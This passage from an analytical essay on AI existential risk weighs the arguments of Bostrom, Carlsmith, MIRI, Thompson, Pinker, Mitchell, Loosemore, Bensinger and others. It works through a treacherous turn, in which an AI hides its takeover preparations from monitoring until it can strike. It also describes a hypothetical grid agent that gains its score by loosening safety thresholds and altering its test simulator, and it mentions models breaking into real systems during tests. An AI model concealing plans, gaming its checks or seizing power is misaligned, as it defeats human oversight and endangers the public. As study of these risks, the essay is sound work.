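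Carlsmith notes that it is unclear how much planning these agents did. Training may simply have reinforced moves that worked, in which case the hiders took the ramp without predicting what the seekers would do with it. If so, a system can acquire resources with less foresight than Omohundro and Bostrom assume.

A misaligned AI might also have no interest in power. Carlsmith imagines an AI meant to supply electricity to two towns, with a faulty objective that leads it to supply only town A during certain storms. This could seriously harm town B, but it does not threaten humanity. The AI would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its service to town A, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid. Carlsmith can imagine a version that plans strategically yet never considers such steps. But the AI's world model would imply that they work, so its planning would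 have to repeatedly ignore useful options. He suspects that training an AI to do this reliably would be "a delicate dance".

Philosophers have also questioned how far instrumental convergence goes. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were random. He found a bias towards keeping their present desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Bales and colleagues object that developers do not pick an AI's desires at random, so Gallow's results may not apply to the systems people build. The same objection applies to any argument for danger based on what most possible goals would favour.

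David Thorstad points to a different gap. Resources may be useful for most goals, but it does not follow that an AI would pursue them, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's discussion of human ambition partly answers this. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People seek more power when it takes less effort, and an AI far more capable than humans might be able to gain a great deal of power easily. This shows how a weak incentive could become a strong one, but not that a trained system would act on it. Carlsmith himself considers the move from incentive to action one of the steps where the argument is most likely to mislead.

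### The treacherous turn

A misaligned AI that seeks power would try to defeat the people who want to contain it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which may be hard to contain but, as Carlsmith puts it, isn't trying to spread.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to win such a contest mainly because it would think much faster than people. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that physical experiments would slow it down, but expects it to need fewer of them. Bales and colleagues describe two other routes to power. AIs might gain it through sheer numbers, because software is easy to copy, or people might hand it over voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones. The last route requires little foresight of human resistance, because people may not resist.

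In the treacherous turn, by contrast, an AI has to foresee resistance while it is still too weak to overcome it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes how this might look from the outside. As driverless vehicles and military robots become smarter, the vehicles have fewer accidents and the robots kill fewer bystanders, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, where it becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. They release it, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning.

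In Bostrom's 2012 paper, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi cooperates with people until it expects to calculate more digits by destroying them. Suppose people will let this AI calculate 100 trillion digits if it cooperates permanently, while a takeover would let it calculate 1,000 trillion. If it tries to take over and fails, people shut it down and it calculates none. Suppose also that an attempt today would have a 2% chance of success. After five years of secret preparation the chance would be 90%, but there is a 30% chance that people would discover the preparations first and shut the AI down.

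| Option | Calculation | Expected digits (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.02 × 1,000 | 20 |
| Wait, then act | 0.7 × 0.9 × 1,000 | 630 |
| Cooperate for good | 1 × 100 | 100 |

The AI waits. For five years, anyone who cannot see its preparations will find it just as helpful as an AI that plans to cooperate for good. If nobody has discovered the preparations by then, a takeover attempt is worth 900 trillion digits, and the AI takes over. If better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 90%, waiting would be worth only 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90 trillion digits, and the AI would do better to cooperate for good.

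This calculation leaves out human deaths. Suppose that a takeover would kill everyone, and that the AI counts those deaths as a loss equal to 850 trillion digits. If it foresees them, a successful takeover is worth only 150 trillion. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 150 = 94.5 trillion, slightly less than cooperation, so the AI leaves people alone. But if its world model omits the deaths, it still values waiting at 630 trillion and goes on to take over. A treacherous turn therefore requires the AI to foresee that people would intervene, as this second AI does, but not that they would die.

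Some versions require an even better model of people. Bostrom imagines an AI that does not mind being shut down, because it expects its programmers to build a successor with a similar goal. It might deliberately malfunction in a way that makes the engineers think they have learned something reassuring, so that they trust the next system more. The AI would have to predict how the engineers will investigate the failure and what they will conclude.

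Bostrom also uses the term for a case that may involve no strategy. An AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still weak, it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it. But if it is strong enough to overcome any resistance, it can act at once, without having pretended to be good or foreseen that anyone would intervene.

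### How the catastrophe follows

MIRI describes three ways a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone. It might use the air, water, food or sunlight that people need to live. It might kill people because they could threaten it, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might fill the Earth with machinery so quickly that the waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable within months.

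Only the second of these requires the AI to intend anyone's death or incapacity. In the other two, the deaths can be a side effect. The AI has to predict that a factory will produce more of what it wants, but it doesn't have to predict what the heat will do to people, or judge that effect to be bad if it does predict it. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require any deaths, because he counts permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

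In his 2014 book, Bostrom called failures that end in existential catastrophe malignant. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the book, summarises the main types. One is perverse instantiation, in which the AI achieves the goal it was given in a way its designers did not foresee and would hate. For example, an AI asked to make people smile might alter their facial muscles. One objection is that such a clever AI would know what its designers meant. According to the guide, it would know, but its goal would still be to make people smile, not to do what its designers meant.

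Another type is infrastructure profusion, in which the AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for achieving its goal. Bostrom's best-known example, apart from paperclips, is an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It converts the solar system into computing hardware, and uses even the atoms in the bodies of the people who wanted to know the answer. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, so the problem did not require a solar system's worth of hardware. However, this does not show what a superintelligence with no other goal would do to find or check a proof.

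The Riemann AI must predict that more hardware would improve its chances of settling the question, which might require only a model of physics and computing. If people tried to stop it, the AI would also have to predict and overcome their resistance, unless it worked too fast for them to respond.

A goal with a natural stopping point may not prevent this. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly ten paperclips, and it has made them. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it checks again, then builds better instruments and rechecks. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but even a tiny gain is a reason to continue if the AI has no other goals and no reason to conserve resources.

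One commenter on the guide proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that if an AI could not understand that instruction, there would be no reason to think it could understand "make 10 paperclips" either. This is a fair point about understanding, but in MIRI's view developers have no reliable way to make an AI adopt either instruction as its goal, however well it understands them.

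### Would a far-sighted AI trade or hold back?

The objection from trade is that even if an AI is powerful and indifferent to people, it would not gain by destroying them. Thompson, an economist, imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If people can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the AI will buy the zinc. If they cannot punish theft but can move their production to a rival AI's territory, the local AI has a reason to take less so that they stay.

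In a harder case, people can neither punish the AI nor leave. It can seize everything this year, or tax people lightly enough that they keep producing. Let *S* be what it gains from seizing everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have stopped producing much, and *T* what it gets each year from taxation. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience, and is the value it places now on a unit of zinc that it will receive next year. Taxation is at least as good for the AI as seizure if

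*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI prefers taxation when *δ* is above two thirds. When *δ* is 0.9, taxation is worth 400 and seizure 190. When *δ* is 0.5, taxation is worth 80 and seizure 110, so the AI takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. He warns that giving an AI short-sighted preferences, in the hope of making it less inclined to seek power, could make a powerful AI more destructive. In his models, the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is short-sighted and people have no credible way to punish it and no means of escape.

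Even an AI with only one chance to steal might not do it. If people produced only enough zinc for themselves, there would be almost nothing to steal. A sufficiently patient AI would then pay them in advance to produce more, while an impatient one would ignore them because stealing so little would not be worth the effort.

All of this depends on people producing something the AI cannot get more easily without them. MIRI's counterexample is that people did not keep trading with horses after inventing the car, and turned many of the surplus animals into glue. A superintelligence could likewise replace human workers with machines. In Thompson's model, this would raise *s*, the yearly gain after seizure. If *s* rises from 10 to 50 in the example above, seizure is worth 550 at a discount factor of 0.9, while taxation is still worth 400. If *s* is at least as large as *T*, taxation is not the better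 choice at any discount factor below 1, however patient the AI is.

Thompson answers with comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at producing zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its processing power, such as interstellar engineering, and would leave zinc production to people. MIRI replies that the AI could build more computing clusters and do both. People also use land and energy that the AI might want for those clusters. In Thompson's models, people survive at subsistence level when the AI ignores them, but the AI can't gain by clearing them off the land. His argument is therefore strongest for an early period when an AI still depends on human labour.

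Survival on these terms might still be an existential catastrophe. Thompson calls the patient AI a "rational autocrat" and accepts that it might enslave people, though he expects it to keep them healthy enough to work. If that arrangement were permanent, it would be the disempowerment in Carlsmith's sixth premise.

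## Would an AI that fails to foresee catastrophe be too stupid to cause one?

Some sceptics argue that the story of a misaligned superintelligence contradicts itself. They say that an AI that sees its plan would be a disaster will stop, while one that doesn't see this is too stupid to carry out the plan against human opposition, so humanity survives in both cases.

An early form of this dilemma appears in Bill Hibbard's 2006 reply to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had described a neural network that learns to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and a superintelligence that tries to produce whatever the network classes as a smile. He thought such an AI might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that it would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human one. Loosemore (2014) recounts the exchange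 in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* and finds Hibbard's reply reasonable.

But this AI, like Bostrom's AI that makes people smile by altering their facial muscles, might know that its designers meant something else. The network that supplies its goal would still classify both kinds of face as smiles, and the AI acts on that classification. Hibbard's objection works only if an AI's goal automatically improves along with its world model.

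### Pinker and Mitchell on common sense

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), calls such scenarios "self-refuting". His examples include an AI that floods a town because its goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and one that puts everyone on a dopamine drip because its goal is to make people happy. Pinker thinks these stories require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. In his view, choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", and so is working out what a speaker intends, so neither is an extra feature that engineers might forget to install.

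However, an AI can only balance the goals it has. If the dam AI's only goal is to maintain the water level, it has nothing to weigh against that goal, no matter how good it is at balancing goals. Pinker comes close to saying this when he criticises people who expect intelligent machines to want power. He writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If so, an AI could understand a request perfectly and not want to fulfil it. His separate point about testing has some force, since ordinary tests catch many faults, but they would not catch an AI that was planning a treacherous turn.

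The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), responds to Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate-control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objects that this AI is supposed to surpass people at almost everything and yet lack common sense. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self. She expects, though she says she can't prove it, that a generally intelligent AI would develop its goals along with its other qualities through being part of human society, so that common sense, values and social judgement would temper how it pursued them.

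Russell's climate system foresees the deaths it causes. It kills people because it predicts that carbon dioxide will then fall. Mitchell's complaint must therefore be that it lacks the judgement to reject such a plan. To rule out such a system, she would have to show that anything so good at prediction must also share human values. Her main evidence is that the two occur together in people, but she also says that human intelligence evolved largely so that we could live in groups, and an AI doesn't have that history.

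### Loosemore's fallible machine

Richard Loosemore's main target is the AI with the dopamine drip, which he calls the Maverick Nanny. He sees a "glaring inconsistency" in supposing that an AI could be too intelligent to stop yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something they violently oppose. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this about benevolence.

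Loosemore thinks people believe such stories because they picture an AI that reasons logically from explicit statements, including statements of its goals, and assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI never reconsiders a conclusion. But a superintelligence, he argues, would know that its concepts are vague, that its information goes out of date and that it has to cut its calculations short. Loosemore imagines programmers telling the nanny that its plan results from a design error. The story makes sense only if the nanny replies "I don't care", which he considers incoherent in a machine that knows it makes errors. He predicts that the machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many loose constraints at once, much as human brains do.

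Knowing that you make errors is a reason to doubt your beliefs. If the nanny believes that drips will raise dopamine levels, it should listen to evidence that they won't. But suppose its goal is simply to raise dopamine levels. When the programmers explain that they wanted people to flourish and wrote the wrong goal by mistake, the nanny can believe them and keep pursuing the goal they wrote without contradicting itself.

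Loosemore would be right if the nanny were instead trying to give people what they mean by happiness and knew it might have misunderstood them. Their protests would then be evidence that it had, which would give it a reason to stop and ask. His argument works for AIs whose goals refer to what people want, but someone has to give them such goals.

Loosemore also suggests adding code that checks the AI's plans against what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI that wanted to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to consult its programmers would rewire them first. Whether it would do so depends on its code. An AI strictly required to get approval from unaltered programmers before acting could not rewire them first, but one whose goal was to have satisfied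 programmers would have a reason to.

A brain-like design does not guarantee good behaviour either. Loosemore points out that the world's seven billion or so people are intelligences of the kind he favours. Some people have committed murder knowing exactly what they were doing.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

An AI can be certain that its actions will cause harm and still go ahead if it gives that harm no weight, like the dam AI with a harm weight of zero. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made this point in a 2013 essay, the best-known reply to the claim that an AI would stop if it foresaw a disaster. He imagined someone who asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that the disaster can't have happened, because a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it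 to be hateful. But the genie may have understood the wish and given it no weight.

Bensinger argues that programmers can't just tell the AI to do what they mean and let it work out the details, because they have to write the first program, which he calls the seed, before any superintelligence exists to interpret it. Suppose they want to tell the AI to adopt better values as soon as it is intelligent enough to understand them. The seed would not know what "better values" meant, as a superintelligence would, so the programmers would have to define the phrase in code, relying on their own imperfect understanding of what people value.

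If the programmers define a seed AI's goal slightly wrong, the seed will grow into a superintelligence that pursues the wrong thing. By then it can see the error and predict that its programmers would want to correct it. But it judges any correction by the goal it already has, and by that standard a correction usually makes things worse. The programmers can't ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because they need the answer before they can safely build it.

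Bensinger also explains why the seed might become very capable without acquiring good values. To start improving itself, it only has to be good at programming, and a good programmer may know little about moral psychology. More intelligence also helps with almost any goal, whereas concern for human welfare helps with very few.

MIRI's comparison with evolution applies here too. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly decide that contraception is abhorrent, as MIRI observes in a research agenda quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023).

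Bensinger's reply refutes the claim that foresight must lead to restraint. It does not establish how likely people are to build an AI that foresees a catastrophe and causes it anyway, a question that became more contentious when language models arrived.

### What language models changed

When Bensinger wrote his essay, no program could reliably work out what someone wanted from a vague request in ordinary English. Ten years later, GPT-4 often could. Matthew Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he thought they had predicted that it would be hard to write down a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and also hard to get an AI to care about that ranking.

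Barnett found evidence for this in a 2017 talk by Nate Soares. Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. He explained that the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. GPT-4 could also label outcomes as good or bad, in text that people could read and check. He suggested that developers could use a later model's judgments of outcomes as the ranking, though they would still have to make an AI care about that ranking.

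The two sides also disagreed about what Bensinger's essay meant. Some readers took it as a warning that an AI would understand its instructions and disobey them. Barnett pointed out that Bensinger's genie follows its programmed goal exactly and ignores only the intention behind it. The argument about the seed supports his reading, because it is about programmers who write down the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky replied below Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping its preferences. Human wishes are complicated, so those preferences have to contain a lot of information, and an AI can have all of that information in its world model without any of it affecting its preferences.

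Another critic compared Barnett's proposal to a program that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program would be short, the critic argued, but nobody would think it had solved the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and would not understand the decision, while a language model could be part of the AI and share its knowledge. Vojta Kovařík, who took a position between the two sides, thought existing models did care about people's preferences, but that the real test was whether much more powerful models would care only about those preferences and keep doing so under pressure. He said he would change his mind if developers could build models that users could not trick into misbehaving, even without separate filters.

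Barnett is right that language models have changed the problem of the seed. Bensinger's programmers had to define human values for a program that understood nothing about them. Developers can now start with a model that already represents much of what people value, and try to train it to act on that knowledge. However, as in Karnofsky's example, training could produce a model that uses this knowledge to win approval. Language models make it less likely that an AI will do terrible things because it doesn't know what people want. But their good answers to moral questions don't show that a far more capable AI would give those answers enough weight.

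### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, offer a more philosophical reason to expect an AI to stop. They argue that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is only about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow.

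Müller and Cannon question whether an AI with only instrumental intelligence could be enough of a threat. A chess program that knows nothing beyond the board is no danger to humanity. It would have to look beyond the game to become dangerous, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it resists being turned off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why an AI that could widen its view like the general would never consider whether its goal was worth pursuing.

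Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can work out that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe to its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it supposedly can't work out that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

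The thought about stabbing combines a prediction with a judgement. Any AI with a good model of human bodies could predict that stabbing hurts. According to the classic argument, the AI could make that prediction and still not try to avoid hurting people.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could consider every thought on the list. But it could consider a thought without accepting it. More intelligence makes some claims harder to accept, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go program measures utility only in games won, then "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for it whenever killing them would not reduce the number of games it wins.

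Häggström adds that a paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by the number of paperclips it would lead to, much as the AI in the titanium-cube example counts cubes, so it would usually keep the goal it has. He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. In return, the other AI promises to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximiser rewrites its goal, but only because this produces more paperclips. Häggström thinks all this reasoning is instrumental, and that both premises therefore need only instrumental intelligence.

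He admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute. A moral realist, who thinks there are objective moral truths, might reject that assumption and argue that if a superintelligence can discover deep truths of mathematics, perhaps it can also discover that paperclips are not worth killing for. But mathematicians can often expose an error by deriving a contradiction from it, and a monstrous goal need not contain one. Parfit's imagined man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays gets no facts wrong. Even if he is irrational, it isn't clear what he would notice if he were more intelligent.

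Häggström identifies three assumptions that together would guarantee that a sufficiently intelligent AI would abandon any immoral goals. An objective morality must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and knowing it must compel the agent to obey it. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that all three hold but gives this some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

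Even a superintelligence that acted on moral truth might not spare us. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. In that case, a superintelligence might convert all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, including human brains, which would produce less. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they do not endorse that view.

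They also concede that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk. They object to the argument that a superintelligence would be an existential threat, so their objection gives little reassurance about powerful systems that lack the broader intelligence they describe.

### Outstanding ability with blind spots

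The other claim in the sceptics' dilemma is that an AI too stupid to foresee a catastrophe would be too stupid to cause one. This assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, so a foolish mistake on one task is evidence of incompetence on all of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this assumption. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to combine performance on all of them into one score. People can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

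Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it can combine superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single domain. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that people can't see. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features that people can't see in the images. A mistake like confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle therefore doesn't prove that the classifier understands nothing, though critics often take it as proof. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they are unintelligent.

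Mitchell now describes AI in a similar way. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she acknowledges that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but says that puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have improved. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on simple word problems after they added irrelevant details, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Newer models might not make the same mistakes. But AI systems have continued to combine great skill with poor judgement in other ways. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models discounted evidence that some computer systems were real and broke into them.

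In 2019 Mitchell doubted that general intelligence could exist without humanlike common sense. She could still say that today's systems aren't generally intelligent in her sense, but an AI might not need general intelligence to cause a catastrophe. Häggström (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument*, argues that sceptics who take comfort in AI's lack of common sense assume, without good reason, that AI must become generally intelligent before it could seize control of the world. Pinker's own account of intelligence also counts against his conclusion. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge for particular tasks. If that is right, a machine might be able to rewire brains without being able to understand requests.

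### From blind spot to catastrophe

Uneven ability easily explains accidents, but a blind spot can lead to an existential catastrophe only if the AI overlooks the harm without overlooking anything its plan depends on. Suppose the dam AI can't predict when engineers will shut the gates. It will keep losing electricity until it learns to predict this or its owners replace it. But if it can't predict that people will drown, its output may never fall, so a system trained only to generate electricity might never learn to predict the drownings. Training is most likely to leave gaps where mistakes don't hurt the AI's performance in training, so an AI whose training ignores human welfare may fail to foresee the deaths of strangers.

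Mitchell describes a real case in which training rewarded a neural network for using the wrong cue. The network learned to classify photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Its accuracy gave the designers no reason to suspect a problem. Similarly, a dam AI that had never encountered a flood might perform excellently in every test without having learned anything about the town.

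Such a gap seems less likely to survive a long struggle with humanity. Once people noticed the danger, they would try to stop the AI, and to defeat them it would have to predict what billions of frightened people would do. It could hardly do that for months without learning that they were dying, though it might still give their deaths no weight. People could also exploit its weaknesses, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep outperforming AI in some areas. An AI with serious gaps in its understanding of people therefore seems more likely to cause an accident, even a very large one, than to win a war against humanity.

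An unforeseen catastrophe is more plausible if the damage becomes irreversible before anyone reacts. For example, an AI might design a new organism or material, understanding its intended use very well but none of its other effects. If people released it widely and the harm appeared only after a delay, the AI would not have to overcome any resistance. The AI's ability and its ignorance would both contribute to the disaster. Whether the disaster could permanently destroy humanity's prospects would depend on how far the organism or material spread and what survived.

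The argument from uneven ability doesn't apply easily to an AI that surpasses people in every domain. Such an AI would be better than people at predicting the consequences of its plans, including one as obvious as the death of everyone on Earth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build an AI without significant weaknesses, but if someone did, the sceptics would probably be right that it would foresee the catastrophe. They would still have to claim that it would then stop, and Bensinger's reply defeats that claim. Uneven ability therefore explains how an AI could cause a catastrophe it failed to foresee, but mainly for systems with significant weaknesses and for disasters that people can't stop in time.

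## Predicting an outcome without recognising it as a catastrophe

An AI could predict every physical result of its plan without recognising that one of them is a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues describe such an agent mathematically. They prove that, under certain conditions, it does worse on average than one that acts at random, unless the designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what matters.

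### The model

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The agent chooses a policy, which is a complete way of behaving, and the environment determines how likely each outcome is under that policy. An outcome is a whole course of events, such as everything that happens on a company's computers over several years. The designer values each outcome at a number between −1 and 1, called the true reward and written r*.

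The true reward is too complicated to write out, so the agent works from a proxy objective that gives each outcome its own score. The designer might program these scores by hand, or train a neural network to predict which of two outcomes people would choose. Either way, the designer must choose the proxy before knowing what the agent will be able to do. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

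To decide what counts as catastrophic, Marklund and colleagues consider two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. They call the best average result from an uninformed policy the "contemporary value", which is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.

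An uninformed reward is a score unrelated to anything the designer wants, such as the output of an untrained network. To maximise this score, a superintelligent robot that knew how the world worked would rearrange the world in a way that would probably be terrible for people. The best average result from an uninformed reward is the "primordial value". In the cases that interest Marklund and colleagues, it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

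They place a safety threshold between these two values and call average performance below it catastrophic. This is a broader notion than existential catastrophe, since it doesn't require anyone to die or the damage to be permanent.

### An agent that runs the power grid

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the model with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens those thresholds, which reduces the number of shutdowns, and alters the simulator so the code still passes. The grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

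An agent with a reason to prevent outages might still risk an enormous one if its proxy counts outages rather than the people they affect. The numbers below are invented to show how this could happen. Suppose the agent is choosing among four plans that would all pass the tests.

| Plan | Expected outages per year | Expected household-hours without power |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 200 | 2 million |
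| Schedule repairs better | 150 | 1.5 million |
| Filter out false sensor readings | 100 | 1 million |
| Loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator | 5.5 | 3.6 billion |

Under the first three plans, each outage cuts power for 10,000 household-hours, so the plan with the fewest outages is also the best of the three for the public. The last plan leaves only five small outages a year, plus a 50% chance of a blackout that cuts off 30 million households for ten days. The proxy counts this blackout as a single outage, so the last plan gets by far the best score, although it is about 1,800 times worse for the public than leaving the code alone.

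An agent that made random changes would do little harm, because engineers would reject its code. A moderately capable agent might find the sensor plan and halve the time that households spend without power. Only a very capable agent could find the last plan and carry it out without anyone noticing.

The company could fix this fault by counting household-hours instead of outages. But that measure would leave out hospitals and water pumps, so the agent might cut them off to keep homes supplied. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to identify them all in advance.

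### What the agent foresees

The grid agent gives the blackout a probability of one half, so it foresees the physical outcome. In terms of the dam calculation, its harm estimate is high and its harm weight is almost zero. It may also predict that engineers would restore the thresholds if they noticed the change, since their response is part of how the environment works. But the model does not require the agent to represent the blackout as bad.

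The agent's policy depends only on the environment and the proxy, so learning the true reward after the designer had fixed the proxy would not change its plan. The model therefore covers both Bensinger's genie, which understands what people want but gives it no weight, and an agent that never understood what people want.

The second kind of agent is hard to imagine in practice if it has complete knowledge of the world, because it could predict the news reports after the blackout, including the word "catastrophe". The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the range of results an agent can achieve carries no information about which results the designer values.

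In this model, an agent can therefore cause a catastrophe without recognising it as one. The model can't show whether an agent could also cause one without predicting it, because it assumes that the agent predicts everything as well as anyone could.

### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem gives the minimum information that a proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above the safety threshold. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

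Suppose the designer lists good outcomes and the agent works down the list until it reaches one it can bring about. The designer can't know in advance which one that will be. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to achieve any given outcome, it will go through about a thousand before it finds one, so the designer has to identify about a thousand good outcomes.

The theorem combines the difficulty of identifying a good outcome with the number of outcomes needed:

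bits needed ≥ D / q.

Here q is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The theorem uses the outcome for which this chance is highest. D depends on the safety threshold, T, and on a baseline, b, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward when an agent maximises the best uninformed reward:

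D = T × log₂(T / b) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T) / (1 − b)).

If T is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If q is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a small file, but people would find it hard to supply the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes. Each choice adds at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 4 billion choices.

Marklund and colleagues use much larger numbers. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte with T at 0.5, b would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. It could conceivably be that small, because an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, and almost all possible records of that length are gibberish. But a designer could rule out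 most of the gibberish with a short rule.

The theorem doesn't allow for such rules. It assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so an agent that knows one blackout is terrible learns nothing about a blackout that starts a second later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same true reward. The bound has the same form, but q is now the chance that the agent can reach a group.

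Whether this makes the designer's task manageable depends on how the outcomes in a group are related. Suppose a group contains 10,000 similar outcomes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being achievable. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where either all of them are achievable or none is. The chance of reaching the group is still one in a thousand, so grouping doesn't reduce the bound. If the chances were independent, the agent could almost certainly achieve at least one of the 10,000, so q would be close to 1 and the bound would fall from 4,000 bits to 4. Real outcomes presumably lie between these extremes. The claim that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information is therefore much less certain than the theorem.

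The theorem also sets only a minimum for how much information a proxy must contain. A proxy that exceeds this minimum could still be unsafe if the information concerned the wrong things. And because the theorem is about averages over many possible designers and environments, a particular agent might do well with a poor proxy by luck.

### Why random behaviour is safe in the model

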